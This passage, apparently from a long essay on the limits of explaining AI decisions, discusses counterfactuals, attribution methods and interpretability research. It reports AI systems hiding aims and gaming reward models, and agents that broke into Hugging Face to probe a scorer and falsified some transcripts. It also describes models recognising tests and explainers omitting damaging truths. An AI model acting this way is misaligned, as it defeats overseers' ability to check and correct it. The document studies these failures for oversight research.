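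Several philosophers defend the use of idealizations in science. Catherine Elgin argues that an idealization can contribute to understanding even though it is false. Angela Potochnik argues that idealizations help people with limited minds find causal patterns in a complicated world. Michael Strevens holds that an idealization shows which factors make no difference to what scientists want to explain. In 2022, Will Fleisher applied these ideas to explainable AI. He argues that a simple model that approximates a network can give people genuine understanding, just as an idealized scientific model does, even though it misdescribes how the network works.

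If an explanation can contain a falsehood and still succeed, that counts against premise 2 even more strongly than the loan example does. But physicists know when the ideal gas model fails. In a strongly compressed gas, the size of the molecules matters, and experiments show by how much. An idealized account of an AI system is equally safe to rely on only if somebody knows when it fails.

### Choosing which truth to report

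The counterfactual about debt is one of many that are true of this applicant, and the lender decides which of them the applicant hears. Two more years in the job would also have added 16 points, as would one more year combined with a debt ratio four percentage points lower. An address outside the penalised district would have raised the score to 614.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this choice gives the lender a great deal of power. At best, the lender uses it to decide what is good for the applicant, and at worst, it uses it to serve its own interests. Reporting more counterfactuals would reduce this power, but reporting enough of them would reveal the whole model, which companies usually want to keep secret.

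The law does not settle the choice either. US credit rules require lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. One method the official guidance suggests is to look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. That method would put time in the job ahead of debt, but a lender looking for the easiest way to reverse the decision might report debt. As Barocas and colleagues observe, the rules also let a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so a lawful reason can be much vaguer than a counterfactual.

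A true counterfactual can also be bad advice, because in real life everything else rarely stays the same. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a person who changes jobs to raise their income and so resets their length of employment. Suppose the applicant here takes a better-paid job and the debt ratio falls to 37 per cent. That adds 16 points, but time in the job falls from one year to zero, which takes away eight. The score is 592, and the system refuses the loan again. If the applicant had stayed another year and got a modest raise that cut the debt ratio to 41 per cent, the score would have reached 600. The lender's statement was true of the system throughout, but it did not cover what would happen if the applicant acted on it.

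An obvious rule is to report the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but somebody has to choose how to measure size because debt, years and postcodes have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, one measure of size produced a grade average of 8.4, about double the usual American maximum. A measure that allowed for how widely each feature varies produced a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The impossible result described the network correctly, but it came from a measure that treated a point of grade average and a point on the exam as equal.

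The same experiment shows that a single counterfactual can hide a factor that matters. When the researchers allowed only real values for race, the search always changed the black students' race to white and left the white students' race alone, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In the loan example, the applicant would have got the loan without the postcode penalty. If the postcode is a proxy for race, a lender who mentions only the debt ratio tells the truth but conceals possible discrimination.

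Sarkar argues that the problem grows with the size of the system. Too much information overwhelms people, so an explanation has a maximum useful length, and as models grow it has to leave out a larger share of what went into the decision. He is right about the share, but the counterfactual about debt would still be exact in a system with a million features. The lender could pass over many more alternatives, though, because a hundred features form 4,950 pairs and a million form about 500 billion.

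### Explanations made after the fact

Many tools for explaining AI do not test counterfactuals on the system itself. LIME, one of the best known, fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single case and presents that model as the explanation. Babic and Cohen (2023) object in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that such an explanation may not give the actual reason for the decision.

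In one analogy, LIME is like a court clerk. A prisoner asks the clerk why a judge refused parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner had not, so the clerk gives that as the reason. It fits the data, but so might good behaviour or voluntary work, and the judge may have had none of these in mind. Blue T-shirts would have fitted equally well if everyone who got parole had worn one.

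The main example is an imaginary law school that uses a network to select students by grade average and entrance exam score. The network separates admissions from rejections with a curved boundary, and the school explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the curve. The line is accurate for applicants near the middle of the range. But for an applicant with an exam score of 175, the line shows a required grade average of only about 3.0, while the network requires 3.4. If she followed the explanation and raised her average to 3.2, the school would reject her again.

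LIME would in fact draw a new line for each applicant, which Babic and Cohen see as a further problem because the lines can contradict each other. The line that explains one applicant's rejection may imply that the school should have admitted another applicant whom it also rejected. The example also bears on Fleisher's defence, because the straight line is a useful idealization for average applicants but a harmful one for applicants at the extremes, and an applicant cannot tell from the line which group she is in.

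The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that the actual reason for a decision often does not matter. A bank that refuses a loan can give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if its system reached the decision in another way. Babic and Cohen reply that people who ask for a reason want the one that actually led to the decision. They disagree largely about which kind of explanation is at issue. Hadfield's bank offers a justification, but an examiner who suspects discrimination needs to know what caused the refusal.

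Testing a counterfactual on the system avoids part of this objection. The lender can run the system with a debt ratio of 37 per cent and see what it decides, whereas the clerk never found out what the judge would have done if the prisoner had held a diploma. Babic and Cohen direct their argument at LIME and similar methods, and accept that letting people run a model themselves can have limited benefits. But the postcode penalty shows that even a tested counterfactual may not reveal the most important reason.

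### When feature attribution fails

Another family of methods gives each feature a number for its contribution to a decision. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common, compare the decision with a baseline, such as the training data or an input with every feature set to zero. Both methods are complete, which means the numbers add up to the difference between the system's output and its average output for the baseline. They are also linear, so if a system only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the number it would have got alone.

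Completeness and linearity do not guarantee that a feature attribution method is accurate. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method with both properties can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting what would happen if a feature changed.

The loan example shows why. Take a baseline applicant with a debt ratio of 20 per cent, and compare two systems that treat all the other features identically:

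- **System A** is the original one. It deducts 2 points for each percentage point of debt, so moving from 20 to 45 per cent costs 50 points.
- **System B** deducts 3 points for each percentage point from 20 to 40 per cent, then gives back 2 points for each one above 40. Moving from 20 to 45 per cent costs 60 points and returns 10, so it also costs 50.

Any complete and linear method gives debt a contribution of −50 in both systems. But if the applicant's debt ratio had been 37 per cent, system A would have scored the application 600 and approved the loan, while system B would have scored it 583 and refused. Someone who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether the loan would have been approved.

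Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two ways an output might respond to changes in a feature near its current value. The proof requires a baseline that includes inputs outside that range and a class of models flexible enough to contain both members of the pair. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but models known to be linear are not, and the methods work correctly on those linear models.

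The theorem concerns the worst case, so networks trained in practice might be easier to explain. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether explanation methods could identify whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the network's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

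Such mistakes could have serious consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on cancer trials that took contributions close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe in general, though not that it was wrong in that case.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extends the negative results to extremely simple functions, where one group of correlated features is enough to make attribution to single features fail. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, so the limits apply to particular forms of explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that people should first define what they want to find out and then choose a method that answers it directly, which may simply mean running the model many times.

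### When an omission is harmless

An omission is harmless if it could not change the answer to the overseer's question. One can test this by keeping everything in the explanation fixed, imagining every possible version of the omitted details that is consistent with it, and asking whether the answer ever changes. The attribution of −50 fails for the question of whether a debt ratio of 37 per cent would have been enough, because the answer is yes in system A and no in system B. The counterfactual about debt passes for that question but fails for others:

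| Overseer's question | Correct answer | Does the counterfactual about debt settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Would a debt ratio of 37 per cent have been enough, all else equal? | Yes | Yes |
| Did debt cost the applicant more points than time in the job, compared with the average? | No | No |
| Would the applicant have got the loan without the postcode penalty? | Yes | No |
| Will a better-paid job that cuts the debt ratio to 37 per cent secure the loan? | No, the score will be 592 | No |

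By this standard, premise 2 is wrong as a general rule, because some shortened accounts keep everything the overseer needs. It may still be right about particular decisions. For example, if the overseer asks whether anything in a decision was objectionable, the explainer can safely omit almost no detail.

It is still hard to know which omissions are harmless. Someone who understood the whole system could tell, but Yampolskiy's argument concerns systems that nobody fully understands. An overseer who can run the system can partly make up for this by testing it. To find out whether the postcode mattered, she can change only the postcode and see whether the result changes. This takes a single run and works even if the network is opaque.

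Showing that nothing important is missing takes far more work. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs an overseer would need to tell whether small changes to a set of features can affect the output. They assume that the output never changes faster than the features do. For ten features, each able to move by 5 per cent, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a change of more than 1 per cent in the output. For one feature, their formula requires only five runs. The runs needed grow exponentially with the number of features, and at the same rate a hundred features would require about 10^40. More efficient tests may exist for systems with a known structure, but the researchers show that their simple test is close to the best possible in the worst case.

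An honest explainer can point out the details that bear on the overseer's question, but a deceptive one can hide them. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tell highly believable lies tailored to particular people's abilities and weaknesses. The loan example suggests that it might not need to lie. It could offer only true counterfactuals, each of which would pass any test the overseer ran, and leave out the one about the postcode. Brcic and Yampolskiy's concern about harmful decisions that also have a harmless explanation is therefore harder to answer, because the harmless explanation may be true.

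The overseer's best protection is to choose the questions herself and run the tests without the explainer's help. But a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The overseer also has to think of the postcode before she can ask about it, and a system that knows far more than she does may be using features that would never occur to her.

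## What interpretability research has recovered

Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to describe them in terms people can use. It might reveal factors that an overseer would never think to test. Its results so far are also the most direct evidence on premises 1 and 2, because they give some idea of how long a faithful account of a real decision is and what a shorter account leaves out.

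### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In each of the model's layers, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain the model neuron by neuron. One likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

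Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with this by training a second network to imitate the blocks of neurons. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, has far more units than the original has neurons, but only a few are active at once. The researchers call these units features. At each layer, the transcoder reads the model's internal state, activates some features, and uses them to predict what the original neurons would produce in that layer and the later ones. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

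loss = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² + λS

- y is the output of the original neurons in a layer and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of it. The first term adds up the squared errors over all layers.
- S is a penalty that rises as more features are active or as they have stronger effects. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty stops the transcoder from using thousands of features for every token, which would leave nobody able to say what each one did. As a result, many features correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token on average.

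### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows how these features combined to produce one token of the answer. The researchers build it in five steps:

1. They run the model on a prompt and substitute the transcoder's features for the blocks of neurons.
2. They add back the difference between the original output and the reconstruction, as "error nodes", and hold attention at the values it had on that prompt. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.
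3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contribute 3. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
4. They remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer.
5. They group related features by hand, then change those features in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

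*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this method to an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

The graph contains a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Other features respond to the word "capital" and activate features for naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together make "Austin" the most likely answer. The shortcut goes directly from the Dallas features to "Austin".

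When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. In a further test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

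These tests do inside the network what changing the debt ratio did for the loan system. They support the short causal explanation that the model answered "Austin" partly because it had identified the state as Texas. The shortcut also contributed. Some of the tests are weaker evidence than they look, because the way the researchers alter features guarantees some of the effects on nearby features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. Several other groups, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools.

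### How much of the computation a graph captures

Without error nodes, the transcoder only roughly imitates the model. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a small research model with 18 layers, using tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Their largest transcoder for this model had 10 million features and matched the model's most likely next token in half of the cases. Its average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7 per cent, although its transcoder had three times as many features.

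Error nodes close this gap in the output but explain nothing. They feed into other nodes, and nobody can say what they represent or where they come from. The full graph is also enormous, with up to millions of connections even for a short prompt. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the researchers compared graphs of different sizes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features or words in the graph, rather than from errors or removed nodes:

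| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are even simpler, with about a dozen labelled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left out necessary but dull parts of the computation, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic, so they chose not to measure how much the diagrams omit.

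These results resemble Yampolskiy's choice between a copy of the network and an inaccurate summary. The full graph reproduces the answer exactly, but nobody can understand all of it, and every readable version is incomplete. However, simplifying the graph loses information gradually, and the short account of the Dallas answer passed its tests though it left out most of the graph. Premise 2 fails for that account if an overseer only wants to know whether the model used the state to find the capital.

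The results are weaker evidence about premise 1, which concerns the shortest possible complete account. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the errors partly to transcoders too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Larger transcoders did better, though with diminishing returns. Some of the current error may therefore have a simple description that no one has found. The same may be true of the apparently patternless remainders in Gross and colleagues' compact proofs.

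The Dallas prompt was also a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from that quarter, and say that even in these examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention causes many of the failures. The model was asked in what year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), and it correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depends on attention, which the method holds fixed. In another case, the model refused a garbled request for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. An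 overseer would especially want explanations for unusual inputs like this one, which a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to reconstruct badly.

### Different accounts of the same computation

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs through different steps than the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function that would give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

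Researchers compared a cross-layer transcoder with a simpler method that trains a separate transcoder for each layer, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". With separate transcoders, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. It also hid a pattern in which the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another. If the original model has that pattern, the shorter graph is easier to read but describes the wrong mechanism. An overseer could learn from either graph whether the model had identified the country, but one who relied on the shorter graph to change the behaviour might intervene in the wrong layer.

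When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features uses the 6 and the 9 to compute the last digit, 5. Another group estimates the size of the sum, and combining the two results gives 95. The two pathways are largely separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in language models differently, as calculations with repeating cycles, like the positions of a clock's hands. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two descriptions complementary and do not claim that theirs is the simplest way to divide up the computation. Some of the features they found do not fit the clock description, but they suspect that some of their less important features are by-products of the cycles.

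The arithmetic study also showed how easily people mislabel features. For two-digit addition, researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 possible problems and see exactly what it does. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they made many mistakes. For example, they thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5. Most concepts an overseer cares about, such as harm or honesty, have no complete list of cases, so similar mistakes would be harder to catch.

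More detail does not necessarily bring better labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. The researchers had to combine such features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

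### Weak results on practical tasks

Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders. Both break a model's internal state into features, but only the transcoder predicts the next step of the computation. Researchers who wanted to reverse-engineer whole models once placed their main hope in sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to share that ambition, but by the time of Robert Wiblin's interview with him (2025), he had given it up and considered sparse autoencoders overrated.

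Simpler tools have often proved more useful. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are boring but "actually work". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cited Anthropic research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal state was more effective than complex methods. His team now chooses problems where it can measure success on existing models, and no longer aims to understand models completely.

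This change of direction is evidence against getting a complete and readable account of a large model, at least with the methods researchers have tried. It is weaker evidence against useful explanations, since an overseer can use a probe to answer a question without a complete account. But someone has to decide what the probe should detect and find examples to train it on, so probes have the same gap as counterfactual tests.

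### Reading concepts that the model does not mention

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present the Jacobian lens, a method for looking inside a model without choosing a property first. It translates an internal state into the words that the state tends to make the model output, immediately or later. For each layer, they measure how a small change affects the final layer, at the same token and at every later one, and average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. To read an internal state, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual procedure for turning its final state into scores for possible words, which gives a ranked list.

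When prompted to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 just counted to five. The lens also produced "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, it showed that the model had recognised a bug in some code or had become suspicious of search results containing hidden instructions.

Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that these representations affect what the model does. When the researchers suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In safety tests, the lens sometimes produced "fake" and "fictional" when the model's answer gave no sign that it had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This partly answers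 the worry that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, because an overseer can check the model's representations as well as its behaviour.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to the small part of brain activity that a person can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside the representations the lens reads, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. Researchers also have to interpret the ranked list of words that the lens produces. "Fake" might mean that the model represents a scenario as invented, or that it represents a person in the scenario as lying, and researchers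 need further tests to determine which, as they do with attribution graphs.

### Looking for deception

Some of the best results come from models that researchers have trained to have a hidden aim. Lindsey and colleagues studied one such model, which Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. It had also learned not to admit this when asked. One bias favoured poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model often wrote such verses, although it had not been directly trained to do so.

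A feature for these biases was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts formatted as plain text. In one poem, the model had a probability of about 48 per cent of adding a verse about the poem itself, and suppressing a group of bias features reduced this to about 12 per cent. The Jacobian lens later gave a similar result on a model trained in this way, producing the words "reward" and "bias". On a model trained to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick".

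In each case, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. An overseer usually wants to establish that a model has no hidden aim at all, which is much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system. If an examination finds no sign of deception, the examiners may have missed it. Nanda also argues that critics often hold methods that study only behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability, though neither kind is highly reliable. Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods, including interpretability.

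In the discussion under the post, one reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. The result would be a fully explained substitute for the model, the exception that Suzuki and Wang allow in their argument. Another participant replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A further concern was that the 99.9 per cent might consist of a very long list of rules of thumb, each sensible but with unpredictable effects in combination.

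The transcoder experiments are a modest version of this proposal, and they suggest that it is far off. A substitute that disagrees with the original on half of the harder tokens could not do the original's job. For ordinary auditing, though, partial success may be very useful. The introduction to Wiblin's interview suggests that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help, provided other methods cover some of the gaps. If a model used an important concept 20 times, and each check independently had a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance of missing it every time would be less than one in a million. But the checks would not be independent if the method had no feature for that concept, and detection failures would not be random if the model was hiding something.

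### The model's own account of its reasoning

Many models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before they answer. An overseer can read it without special tools, but it is useful as a causal explanation only if it matches how the model reached its answer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a few arithmetic prompts. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 64 as a step in a longer problem. The graph showed features that calculate the root, so the written step was faithful. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate on its own. It wrote a value anyway, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph, though their method might have missed one.

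In the third prompt, a user asked for the same cosine multiplied by 5 and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it would multiply by next. The chain of thought presented 0.8 as a calculated result and did not mention that it came from the user's answer.

To check this, the researchers varied the number the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the user's number. In the square root problem, it always got 8, despite some second-guessing. This part of the test needed no access to the network's internals, so an overseer could run it on any system that lets her change the prompt. She would need to suspect that the hint mattered, but hints and other cues are easier to list than the features inside a network.

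The unfaithful step would also have failed as a justification, since a calculator gives a cosine of about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. But a chain of thought might be a valid justification and still be a false causal explanation. For example, the usual school method for adding 36 and 59, which carries a 1 from the units to the tens, proves that the answer is 95, but it does not describe the parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

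These experiments show that a chain of thought can misrepresent its causes, but they cover too few prompts to establish how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result beforehand. They also could not explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention.

A chain of thought also helps produce the answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues. Once the model had written 0.8, for example, multiplying by 5 led to 4. In a task that takes hours, a model has to record plans and intermediate results somewhere, and the record becomes hard to fake without interfering with the work. This is a reason to trust chains of thought more on long tasks than on short ones, as long as the model keeps its records in ordinary language. Several participants in the discussion of Nanda's post expected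 that future systems might reason in internal codes instead, though one of them thought researchers would still be able to interpret such codes to some extent. Another concern is that models may write with an audience in mind, since, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, they may know that someone is probably monitoring their chain of thought.

### The motives behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators then had an unusual opportunity to reconstruct why AI agents had made a harmful decision that no one had ordered. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly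 on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and chains of thought.

Each agent had to break into a test program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to want information about how the automatic scorer worked.

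The messages and transcripts show that the agents had already found a way to produce the flags without completing the tasks, so they had little need to steal them. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check. The attack therefore grew out of a false assumption. Investigators could hardly have identified it from a list of the agents' actions, but it appears in the text because the agents discussed it with each other and planned around it.

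The chains of thought also show agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joining in anyway, which rules out the innocent explanation that none of them noticed. At least one agent refused to take part and, in the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, described another agent's activity as malicious.

This evidence makes a strong case for the agents' general motive, though the text of any single agent is less reliable. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, which gave them a reason to write misleading ones, and they looked for ways to alter the records. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. But many agents wrote openly about cheating, and their private reasoning matched both their messages and their later actions. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have invented the same false motive and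 then acted on it consistently.

The findings are also uncertain because the investigators could not read all of the more than one thousand very long transcripts themselves. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data, and they could not tell what some passages of reasoning meant. OpenAI also limited how many passages they could publish word for word, although METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it notes. Most individual passages were readable, and the investigators' main difficulty was the length of the complete record. This fits premise 1 better than the idea that the reasoning was beyond human understanding.

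The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it does not establish why the models were inclined to act this way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry would have to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Chains of thought are poorly suited to answering either question, because an agent may state its reasons accurately without having information about how training produced them, and its reasoning in one situation may not predict what it would do in another.

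### Concepts that people do not have

All of these results come from systems that use largely familiar concepts, such as states, capitals, rewards and tests, but a superintelligence might not do so. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research who later worked on the transcoder studies, considered this problem in 2019. Evan Hubinger reported his views in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah confirmed in a comment that the account was fairly accurate.

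Olah expected interpretability to fall, rise and then fall again as models improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. More capable models should develop clearer concepts, closer to human ones, until they reach roughly human ability. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to remain clear but become increasingly alien. He did not say that people would be unable to understand them. In a later comment, he predicted that such concepts would be very useful to anyone who mastered them but would take "more and more effort to understand".

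This claim is more moderate than premise 3, and Olah was also optimistic about complete explanations. He thought researchers could eventually translate a network into code that people could understand, even if it was as long as the Linux operating system's kernel. Gabriel Goh, a member of his team, said in the same discussion that the translation should be able to replace the network without losing accuracy. The transcoders of 2025 fall well short of that standard.

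The evidence for the first part of Olah's forecast is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues found richer abstractions in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in their small 18-layer model. Lindsey and colleagues found that features that work the same way in several languages were more common in Haiku than in a less capable model. Yet the transcoder reconstructed Haiku less accurately, even with more features. So a model's concepts can become clearer while its overall computation becomes harder to describe. Daniel Filan made a related objection in a review of Hubinger's post, arguing that neuroscientists still struggle to recover people's concepts from the wiring of the brain, even when other people easily understand those concepts.

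The second part of the forecast is largely untested. Haiku was a lightweight model when Anthropic released it, and neither the Dallas prompt nor two-digit addition requires ideas that people lack. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, independently reached a similar view. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, he guessed that systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts that people can understand, and he proposed having those systems oversee much stronger ones. Hubinger likewise thought that interpretability might keep improving if AI tools assisted the human overseer. Both researchers accept that unaided people may eventually fall behind, but neither gives evidence about when.

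Researchers might be able to teach people some unfamiliar concepts, as they have tried to do with chess grandmasters, but they would have to find the concepts first, and current methods could make that difficult. People label a transcoder's features by looking for something familiar in the examples that activate them, and the Jacobian lens can only produce words from the model's vocabulary. If a model used a concept that had no name, the lens might return a few loosely related words, which an overseer could easily mistake for a rough description of a familiar idea.

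## Whether some explanations exceed every human mind

Premise 3 is that the complete account of some decisions exceeds every human mind. Yampolskiy needs an account that no human could completely understand, not just one that is hard to follow because of enormous records or unfamiliar concepts. He supports the premise with arguments about the number of states a mind can have, IQ, classes of computing machine and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and he cites work by the computer scientists Arthur Charlesworth and José Hernández-Orallo. Philosophers have also debated for decades whether there are truths that humans cannot understand.

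### Counting mental states

A human mind has a finite number of possible states. There is no largest possible mind, so some minds would have far more states than any human one. Yampolskiy applies the pigeonhole principle, under which ten pigeons cannot occupy nine holes without sharing. A person cannot have a separate mental state for every state of a much larger mind, so that person could not tell some of the larger mind's states apart. He concludes that people can never fully understand such a mind.

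The counting is correct if understanding a system means being able to hold each of its exact states in mind, but people do not normally require that. A counter with 10^30 binary digits would have thousands of times more digits than a human brain has atoms, and nobody could remember even one of its readings. Yet one sentence explains how it works: every pulse adds one, carrying from digit to digit as in ordinary addition. The same rule explains particular events. For example, if the five-millionth digit changed from 0 to 1, it did so because all the lower digits were 1 when a pulse arrived.

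An ordinary phone stores around a trillion bits, and no engineer could recite them. Engineers can still explain why the phone did something, because most of the bits made no difference to that event and the rest followed known rules.

State counting would matter only for a decision that depended on a huge number of details with no pattern. Like the counting argument for premise 1, it does not show that any such decision exists. It also does not account for writing, which lets a person distinguish far more states than they could without it and examine a long record one page at a time.

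### The IQ barrier

Some subjects require a certain level of ability to master, which is one reason universities set entrance exams. Yampolskiy cites average scores on the quantitative part of the GRE, an exam for American graduate schools, where students planning to study mathematical sciences scored 163 and those planning to study history scored 148. He predicts that people could not understand any concept that required an IQ above about 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. He adds that the barrier may be much lower in practice, since people also have limited memory and attention. Adults often give small children simplified or false answers about where babies come from, and he expects a similar or larger gap in understanding when a superintelligence explains itself to adults.

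He is right that ability matters. Many people who try to learn advanced mathematics fail in the time they have. But the GRE scores partly reflect which students choose each subject and what they have practised, so they do not show what a historian could learn with good teaching.

An IQ score gives a person's rank among other people, not the difficulty of the ideas that person can understand. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 10^23 would reach it, and the top scorer among eight billion people would get about 195. The scale and the size of the population therefore explain why nobody scores 250. If everybody became much better at reasoning, the designers would rescale the tests to keep the average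 at 100.

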